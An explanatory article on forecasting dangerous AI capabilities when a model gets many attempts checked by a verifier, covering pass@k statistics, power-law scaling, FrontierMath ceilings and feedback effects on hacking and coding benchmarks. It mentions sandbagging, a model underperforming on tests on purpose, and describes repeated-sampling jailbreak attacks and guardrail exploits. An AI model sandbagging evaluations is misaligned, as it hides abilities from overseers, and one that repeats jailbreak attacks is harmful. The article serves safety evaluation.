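# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities when a model gets many attempts and a verifier checks them

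## Attempts, verifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations

Repeated sampling means running an AI model many times on the same task and keeping any result that works. A model that fails on its first try may still succeed on its fortieth, provided that something can recognise the success. Programmers and mathematicians use the technique to get more out of existing models, but it also complicates safety testing. AI developers and governments test new models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. These tests usually give a model far fewer tries than a determined attacker could, and fewer still than the millions of people who use a popular model. Forecasting dangerous capabilities under repeated sampling means using the results of those few tries to estimate what would happen with many more.

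### Why a task has a success rate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same question often gets two different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but some variation remains in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced this variation mainly to server load. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different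 order can give a slightly different sum, and sometimes a different token.

Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. The environment they act on adds further randomness to their results. For an agent, one attempt is one complete try from a fresh start, however many steps it takes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on repairing real software bugs and counted the whole back-and-forth between the model and its tools as a single attempt.

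Whether a model can do a task is usually a matter of probability rather than a yes-or-no question. The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed number that is not known exactly. The outcome can vary between attempts, but p stays the same. However, p also depends on the conditions under which the model is tested. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that a different resource limit or scoring rule gives a different p.

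Success rates can differ enormously between tasks that look alike. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, and included three of the short exercises used to test it. Codex's success rate was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts, for undoing a simple scrambling of a text's letters in groups of three.

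### What the verifier contributes

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt. For code, it can be a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. For a mathematical proof in a formal language, it can be a proof checker. In hacking exercises, it often checks for a "flag", a secret string that the attacker can read only after breaking in. In biology, it may be a laboratory assay.

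Without a verifier, a correct attempt may go unnoticed among many wrong ones. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct, from precision, how often one can identify the correct attempt. In the Codex results, a further-trained version of the model solved 37.7% of the exercises with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, and unit tests to find a working one, it solved 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing among the 100 without the tests, by taking the attempt with the highest average probability per token according to the model, and that solved 44.5%. About five-sixths of the gain from the extra attempts therefore depended on using the tests to recognise correct programs that the model had already generated.

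### From one attempt to many

The standard measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. The usual formulas assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, but real verifiers sometimes make them.

For one task the formula takes two steps. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that all k fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. At least one success is the opposite of k failures, hence

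$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task (p = 0.02), ten attempts produce at least one success 18% of the time, and a hundred do so 87% of the time. The chance that a thousand attempts all fail is below one in 500 million. The probability of at least one success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts (multiplying 2% by ten gives 20%, close to the true 18%). It then levels off because more sets of attempts contain several successes, and only the first one counts. Thirty-five attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and the first success takes 50 attempts on average.

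The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it covers parallel attempts but not serial ones that build on earlier attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this leaves out methods in which a model reflects on its earlier answers, repairs code after seeing an error message, or adapts an attack that has just failed.

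Evaluators usually report pass@k as an average over a set of tasks. To get the right average, they have to calculate pass@k for each task first. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of a set in which three-quarters of the tasks have a success rate of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8. Putting the average success rate, 0.35, into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%, but calculating pass@5 for each kind of task and then averaging gives 75%. The correct figure is lower because some of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model would have solved anyway. Because success rates differ between tasks, a curve of pass@k against k averaged over many tasks can also have a quite different shape from the curve for one task.

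Pass@k is a poor guide to how useful a model is in ordinary work, where a customer wants the task done every time. For that purpose, Milletarì and Kundu use the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Someone trying to break into a computer system may need only one success, so failed attempts matter little if they use few resources and go unnoticed. Pass@k is therefore often the more relevant measure for assessing harm.

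### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator runs the model n times on a task, counts c successes, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure itself from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, supplied the estimator that has since become standard:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

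The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n recorded attempts, and the numerator is the number of those selections that contain only failures. One minus the fraction is therefore the share of selections with at least one success. The evaluator computes this share for each task and averages the results. For Codex, n was 200 and k went up to 100.

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them miss the one success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, since the success is equally likely to be among the five attempts picked or the five left out.

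Putting the observed rate of one in ten into the formula for pass@k gives 0.41, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. If the true success rate is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 41%. Over many repetitions of the ten-attempt test, the standard estimator averages 41%, while the shortcut averages only 35% because the formula is curved and the errors from lucky and unlucky counts don't cancel. In a safety test, underestimating the chance of success is worse than overestimating it.

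The standard estimator also cannot give pass@k when k is larger than n, the number of attempts made on each task. Its denominator is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, which is zero when k exceeds n, so the expression is undefined. Singh and Singh prove that, outside special cases, n attempts per task determine the average pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Any estimate for larger k depends on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

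If all n attempts fail, the estimated chance of success within k attempts is zero for every k up to n, but this does not prove that the model lacks the ability. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, yet the same model has an 87% chance of solving the task at least once in a hundred attempts.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations and capability thresholds

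A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), these abilities include cyberattacks, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and acting without human control. Some evaluations give the model a task and score the result. Others are uplift studies, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as comparisons between people with access to an AI system and people with only a baseline resource, such as the internet. Repeated sampling is most directly relevant to tests in which the model does the task itself.

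The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. Elicitation includes writing better instructions and adding scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools such as a calculator or a web browser. It also has to account for possible sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test. The number of attempts is another elicitation choice that is easy to overlook. Whatever the evaluator chooses, the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The Singapore document states explicitly that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

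Evaluation results can determine which safeguards a developer applies. Several leading developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that legislation increasingly requires such thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. As its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August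 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If an evaluation misses an ability because it allowed too few attempts, the developer may never apply the safeguards that the threshold requires.

### The gap between testing and use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day. Tests are small mainly because large ones are expensive. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 attempts per problem for short mathematics and programming questions, but stopped at 250 for software repair to limit the cost. An evaluator also has to spread the budget over many tasks and kinds of harm, whereas an attacker can spend everything on one target.

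Large numbers of attempts arise in two ways. One attacker may repeat the same task many times, in which case the outcome depends on that task's success rate. Or many users may send different requests, nearly all of them harmless or ineffective, with a few that work unusually well. According to the Singapore document, a single public competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. In both cases, small probabilities matter. An event that happens once in 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 attempts, but will happen about ten times in a million attempts.

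Pass@k counts a task as solved after one success, so it can never exceed 100%, but when there are many targets, each further success adds harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by each success. A tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises expected harm as much as a tenfold increase in the success rate.

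Cost often limits attackers. The useful measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts and checks divided by the number of true successes. If an attempt and its check together cost one dollar and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.02, a success costs 50 dollars on average. A weak model can have a lower cost per success than a stronger one. In software repair, five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap model with freely available weights, cost about 12 cents per solved problem at 2024 prices, calculated from figures in Brown and colleagues. Single attempts with the stronger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 54 and 64 cents per solved problem. All three figures exclude the cost of running the tests.

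How much reassurance a failed test offers therefore depends on how fast the chance of success rises with the number of attempts, which dangerous tasks have a verifier that can identify a successful attempt, and whether a test with a few attempts can predict the results of thousands or millions.

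## How success grows with the number of independent attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on five sets of tasks. They drew 128 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH, which both contain mathematical word problems. In MiniF2F-MATH, a model has to prove 130 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite tests software repair using real bug reports from open-source projects, where each bug has a known fix that changes a single file.

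Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite. The researchers checked every final answer to the word problems against the answer key. A real user would not have the key, so those results show what a model could achieve with a perfect verifier.

Pass@k rose steadily on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with a single attempt. About 11% of the bugs had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same code, but the results were similar without those bugs.

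Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Over 10,000 attempts, the share of problems solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B on CodeContests, and from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M on MATH. The Pythia figure probably includes some lucky guesses, because many MATH answers are short numbers and the check covered only the final answer. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in more than 90% of the 105 correct answers they read, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B, a much stronger model, on GSM8K.

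### The shape of the curve

Brown and colleagues found that an exponentiated power law fits most of their curves:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp\left(-a\,k^{-b}\right).$$

The constants a and b are positive and differ between models and task sets. The constant a sets the success rate with one attempt, and b controls how quickly further attempts help. For SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the two published endpoints has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, compared with a measured 29.6%. It gives 32% at ten attempts and about 50% at 100, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of percentage points. The formula is empirical and does not always fit the data. For example, Llama-3-8B's results on the Lean proofs visibly depart from it.

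Models from the same family had curves of similar shape. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the curve for a larger Llama model looks like the curve for a smaller one shifted to the left. The larger model needs fewer attempts to reach a given success rate, but raising that rate from, say, 20% to 40% requires multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for both.

That head start justifies the larger model's extra compute on some tasks but not on others. When Brown and colleagues held total inference compute fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better with the same compute. One therefore has to measure, for each task, whether many attempts with a weak model can replace a few with a strong one.

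### Repeated attempts by 2026 agents

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and most of the tasks needed only a single written answer. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested recent agents on 105 software tasks. The agents could edit code, run the program, look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. Hidden tests checked the result. Three models made three attempts at every task.

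On the 29 tasks that involved repairing video games, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 (37.9%) on its first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two attempts and 18 (62.1%) within three. The jump from 37.9% to 58.6% overstates the benefit of a second attempt, because Astra was unlucky in the first round. Its average success rate across all three rounds was 50.6%, so allowing three attempts raised the share of tasks solved by 11.5 percentage points over an average single attempt.

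The weaker models gained about as many points from a lower base. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from an average of 20.7% to 31.0% within three attempts, and Claude Fable 5 from 27.6% to 41.4%, so both solved about 50% more tasks. On the 36 web tasks, the three models gained only 6 to 8 points. These samples are small, and the 29 game tasks come from just 12 games, so a different selection could change the figures considerably.

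Astra solved 18 of the game tasks at least once in three attempts. It solved ten of these in all three attempts and eight in only one or two. It failed the other 11 tasks all three times, but three attempts are too few to show that it cannot solve them.

Government testers have found the same inconsistency in hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by governments and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia. The testers gave two unnamed open models ten attempts at each task in two sets of capture-the-flag exercises: Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. One model, Model E, succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on Cybench.

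On Intercode, Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 tasks (49%), solving them in some attempts and failing in others. Model F had mixed results on 45 (57%). With a single attempt per task, the results on about half the tasks would have depended on chance. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

They also found that uncertainty about the average success rate shrank little after five attempts. This helps in planning a test of average performance, but five attempts are too few to detect the small success rates that matter to a persistent attacker.

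Longer attempts did not substitute for more attempts. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. It seems to have used the extra tokens on approaches that were not working.

### Why average failure falls so slowly

The formula for a single task predicts much faster progress than any of these averages show. If every bug in SWE-bench Lite had a success rate of 15.9%, 20 independent attempts would solve 97% of them, and 250 would solve almost all of them. In the experiment, 44% of the bugs were still unsolved after 250 attempts.

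Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed attempts by Pythia models at 128 MATH problems, and data that Hughes and colleagues collected in 2024 on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The jailbreaking data covered repeated attacks on several well-known models, using 159 harmful prompts.

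For each problem or prompt, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, with each additional attempt multiplying it by 1 − p. The average failure rate over the whole set usually fell as a power law, which means that each doubling of attempts multiplied it by a constant factor. Each further reduction therefore took many more attempts than the last.

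Both patterns can hold at once because tasks differ in difficulty. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the set, which describes how many tasks have a success rate near each value of p. The average failure after k attempts is then

$$\text{average failure}(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp .$$

After k = 1,000 attempts, a model has almost certainly solved a task with p = 0.01, since the chance of 1,000 failures is about one in 23,000. A task with p = 0.0001 still has a 90% chance of being unsolved. Nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks whose success rate is around 1/k or lower. As k grows, that cut-off moves towards zero, and average failure falls only as fast as the share of tasks below the cut-off shrinks. The rate of decline therefore depends on the left tail of the distribution, the tasks with success rates near zero.

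Now suppose that near zero the density behaves like a power of p, so that f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1) for some positive constants C and b. The share of tasks with a success rate below 1/k is then (C/b) k^(−b), which is already a power law in k. To get the exact constant, one can replace (1 − p)^k by the close approximation e^(−kp), which holds for small p, and integrate:

$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

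Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a given b it is just a number.

Schaeffer and colleagues turn this argument into two theorems. They work with the negative logarithm of average pass@k, which nearly equals the average failure rate when that rate is small. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one.

Their theorem on sufficiency states that a power-law left tail always produces a power law in the number of attempts. If, for all p below some positive value,

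$$f(p)=C\,p^{\,b-1}+O\!\left(p^{\,b-1+\theta}\right),\qquad b,\,C,\,\theta>0,$$

where the O term is a correction that becomes negligible near zero, then for large k

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k)\sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Their theorem on necessity runs in the opposite direction. Under mild regularity conditions, a power law in the number of attempts can only come from a power-law left tail. If, for large k,

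$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k)\sim A\,k^{-b},\qquad A,\,b>0,$$

then

$$f(p)\sim \frac{A}{\Gamma(b)}\,p^{\,b-1}\qquad\text{as } p\to 0 .$$

With exponent b, halving the remaining failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. If b = 1, which occurs when tasks' success rates are evenly spread near zero, it takes twice as many. When success rates are concentrated near zero, b is smaller, and halving the failures takes four times as many attempts if b = 0.5 and 32 times as many if b = 0.2.

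### A worked example

Statisticians often use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from zero to one, to describe how probabilities vary. If the success rates in a set of tasks follow Beta(0.5, 1), their density is f(p) = 0.5 p^(−1/2), so the set contains many hard tasks but is not especially hard overall. The mean success rate is one third, and half the tasks have a success rate above 25%.

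*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average probability that all k attempts fail when the per-attempt success rate p varies across tasks as Beta(α, β). This probability is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. The table compares Beta(0.5, 1) with a set in which every task has p = 1/3.

| Attempts per task | Average failure, p follows Beta(0.5, 1) | Average failure, every task has p = 1/3 |
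|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷ |

A test with one attempt per task could not distinguish these two sets. After 100 attempts per task, 8.8% of tasks in the first set remain unsolved on average, while a failure in the second would be extremely unlikely. The theorem's approximation for the first set, 0.5 × Γ(0.5)/√100, gives 8.9%. Because b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts average failure by about a factor of ten, as the rows for 10 and 1,000 attempts show.

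In the Beta(0.5, 1) set, one task in ten has a success rate below 1% per attempt. These tasks make up about 84% of those still unsolved after 100 attempts.

Bay and Yearick also prove that, for any given mean success rate, spreading the success rates further apart can only lower average pass@k.

### When the power law does not appear

Some sets of tasks have too few hard cases to produce a power law. In the jailbreaking data, the average failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of prompts with very low success rates per attempt, since repeated attacks succeeded on all 159 prompts within the allowed number of attempts. If every task's success rate per attempt is at least some fixed value above zero, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially, at a speed determined by the hardest task.

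The tail may depend a lot on how people choose the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are common in benchmarks because designers want a spread of difficulty, with tasks neither too easy nor too hard. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish and study curves with a striking pattern. If so, the slow improvement in a published curve partly reflects the benchmark, and a set of dangerous tasks that nobody selected this way could produce a quite different curve.

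A benchmark's average success curve poorly describes one attacker with one target. That attacker's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, at a rate set by p, the chance that a single attempt on that target succeeds. This holds even where the benchmark's curve has flattened, because the flattening comes from other tasks with much lower success rates. An attacker who can choose among many targets does better still, because they can skip the hard ones.

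### What ends the rise

Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of attempts grows, average pass@k approaches a ceiling equal to the share of tasks with p > 0. This is because a task with any positive success rate is eventually solved if the model keeps trying.

In theory, a language model might have some chance of success on every task. Brown and colleagues point out that if random sampling gives every possible text some probability, unlimited attempts will eventually produce any answer. In practice, many systems remove unlikely tokens before each draw. In the joint testing exercise, each of Model F's tokens was drawn from the 64 most likely at that step, and a further setting often narrowed the selection. A solution that requires a token outside that selection has zero probability.

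Far more often, a task's success rate is above zero but too low to matter. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) illustrates this with a ten-step problem. If the model gets each step right half the time, p is about one in 1,000, and it has an even chance of solving the problem within 709 attempts. If it gets each step right only one time in ten, p is one in ten billion, and it needs about seven billion attempts for the same chance. Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which may be an example of such a low success rate. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

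Missing information can also keep p at or near zero. In the CUA-SWE tasks on running online services, the agent needs facts that appear only on the application's screens. With one attempt per task, Astra solved none of these 20 tasks when it could use only code and text commands, and 16 when it could also see and use the screens. More attempts without the screens would have helped much less than access to them. When pass@k levels off, evaluators should therefore check whether the agent is missing a tool before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

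#### Low diversity among attempts

Independent attempts can still closely resemble one another. If a model strongly favours a few approaches to a problem and none of them works, most attempts repeat the same mistakes. The single-task formula still holds, because p already includes the low chance of trying something different. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem beyond what the problem's success rate explains. Low diversity lowers the success rate on such problems, which moves them into the left tail of the distribution of success rates across tasks.

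*HypoSpace* (2025) measured this kind of repetition with puzzles that have many valid answers, such as finding every network of causes that fits a set of observations. Frontier models of the time usually gave valid answers, but repeated sampling kept returning the same few and missed many others. The repetition would not reduce pass@k if any valid answer counted as a success, but it would matter in research, where several hypotheses may fit the existing data and only one is true.

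*MOOSE-Star*, a 2026 paper on training models for scientific discovery, found a related limit when it tested whether brute-force sampling could arrive at the hypotheses of published papers. A reasonable share of individual attempts succeeded, but the share of papers with at least one success levelled off as attempts increased. The successes were concentrated on the easier papers. For the harder ones, a single attempt had to find the right earlier ideas and combine them correctly, so its chance of success was the product of two small probabilities.

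Raising the temperature makes attempts more varied but less reliable. In the joint testing exercise, Model E's average success rate fell at temperatures above 0.85, while the average for Model F, which had a restricted choice of tokens, changed little. A higher temperature could lower the average and still raise pass@10 if it made a few tasks solvable that previously weren't, so an evaluator interested in many attempts should tune the temperature for pass@k directly.

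#### FrontierMath

The most detailed evidence of a ceiling comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 on 290 of the problems 32 times each. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so GPT-5 was unlikely to guess them by luck.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 |
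|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

Each doubling of attempts added less than the one before. Under a pure power law, every doubling would multiply the negative logarithm of pass@k by the same factor. The factor calculated from these counts rises from 0.86 for the first doubling to 0.96 for the last, so the curve flattened faster than a power law would. A group of problems with success rates at or very near zero would produce this pattern. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's pass@k would level off below 50%.

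As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. If the average success rate on those ten problems were 0.3% or more, the chance of seeing no successes would be at most 5%. It is therefore unlikely that many of the unsolved problems are only moderately hard for GPT-5, but the check cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one in 10,000. Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that the curve could keep rising very slowly without limit.

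Adding other models helped less than one might expect, because different models tended to solve the same problems and fail on the same ones. Epoch AI pooled all 127 runs it had, from several developers' models, and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run did. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it alone could search the web. Epoch AI put the overall ceiling at about 70%, with a generous allowance for further runs of every model.

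Newer systems show a similar overlap on the CUA-SWE game tasks. With one attempt each, 11 different models and agent systems together solved 17 of the 29 tasks, while Astra alone solved 18 in three attempts. Switching models therefore does not reliably overcome a shared weakness, although it may help when one system has a tool that the others lack.

Some apparent ceilings come from errors in the test. Brown and colleagues found only one GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model failed in all 10,000 attempts, and that problem's answer key was wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In the part of the benchmark used for the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. The estimate had allowed for errors in only 10% of problems. A correct solution cannot match a wrong answer key,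 however often the model finds it, so faulty problems probably accounted for some of the missing 30%.

Newer models soon exceeded the estimated ceiling as well. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of the same part and 88% on Tier 4, a separate group of exceptionally difficult problems. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave that model's Tier 4 score as 98%. The corrections raised scores for all models, so better mathematics does not explain the whole difference. Even so, the ceiling had looked fairly solid after 127 pooled runs, and newer models passed it after about eight months. It described what the models of October 2025 could do with the tools they had, so a safety case that relies on such a ceiling needs a new measurement for each new model.

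## When later attempts build on earlier failures

In the experiments described so far, each attempt began with no record of the ones before it. An agent working on a real task usually keeps such a record. When a verifier rejects an answer, the agent can rule that answer out, look for the mistake or switch to another approach.

Even a rejection with no explanation can help a lot, because models tend to repeat a few answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 5% of the time. Ten independent attempts will include the right answer only about 40% of the time. But if one rejection makes the model stop giving the common wrong answer, and the other answers keep their proportions, the next attempt has a 50% chance of being right. An error message that shows where a program failed can help even more.

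The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer applies, because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Let h_j be the probability that attempt j succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. Then

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-h_j).$$

If attempts are independent, every h_j equals p and this formula reduces to the earlier one, which gave an 18% chance of success within ten attempts at p = 2%. If each failure instead raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, from 2% on the first attempt to 11% on the tenth, the chance of success within ten attempts is 49%. Failures can also lower the next attempt's chance, for example when a model keeps returning to a bad idea. If each failure halves that chance, starting from 2%, the total chance of success stays below 4%, however many attempts the model makes.

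The standard estimator of pass@k fails for the same reason. It treats the recorded attempts as interchangeable, but the seventh attempt in a series depends on the first six. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the estimator could not be used once the agent revised its instructions after each failure. Evaluators can instead treat a whole session, from a fresh start to the final submission, as one attempt. Separate sessions are independent, so the usual formula applies, but a long session with many submissions counts as only one observation.

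### What correctness feedback adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of feedback in detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew on 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and on seven benchmarks. Six of the models took the five main benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many subjects, with no multiple choice.
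- FrontierMath: 12 of its public problems.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering tasks.
- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, graded against criteria that physicians wrote.

The other two benchmarks test hacking. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

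Each model had five sessions per task in each condition. The token limit per session ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. When a session grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the older part. On the main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per session, but the session ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

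In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it saw only a message that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, the main analysis scored each session by its best submission, as if a perfect verifier had picked it out afterwards. The difference between the conditions therefore shows how much feedback helps by guiding later attempts, separately from its use in recognising a success.

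The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the last HealthBench figure, which is in that benchmark's own points. The resubmission columns give the gain from the first submission to the best result in the session. The last column gives the gain from raising the token limit above the highest one in common use.

| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | Larger token limit |
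|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +11.7 (1 to 10 million) |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +0.3 (16 to 30 million) |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) |

Feedback helped by far the most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission with feedback roughly doubled the success rate. Without feedback, 98% of sessions there ended because the model kept repeating an answer, right or wrong. With feedback, about half ended in a correct answer, and the gains continued for about 13 submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample against two stronger models, they found that the grader, another AI model, had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so lenient grading does not explain the gains.

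However, such feedback is least realistic on this benchmark, because someone who can tell a model whether its answer to an obscure expert question is right usually knows the answer already. Software tests can give similar feedback in real use, but on the two software benchmarks, feedback added only 3 to 4 points over resubmission without it. Its effect on eventual success was statistically clear only on SWE-Bench Pro. One likely reason for the small gain is that agents on these tasks can already run their code and see errors before submitting.

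Larger token limits added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, even though resubmission helped on both. On both benchmarks, models achieved 90% of the gain from resubmission within three or four submissions, and most unsuccessful sessions ended in repetition before the tokens ran out. An evaluation that accepts only one answer can therefore underestimate a model even if its token limit is generous.

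Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam averaged about 12 points but varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

### Larger budgets on hacking tasks

Extra tokens improved performance more consistently on hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. A model counted as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling, which is a low bar. The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones were the oldest, at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

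Models always received feedback on these tasks, so the results cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of simply working longer.

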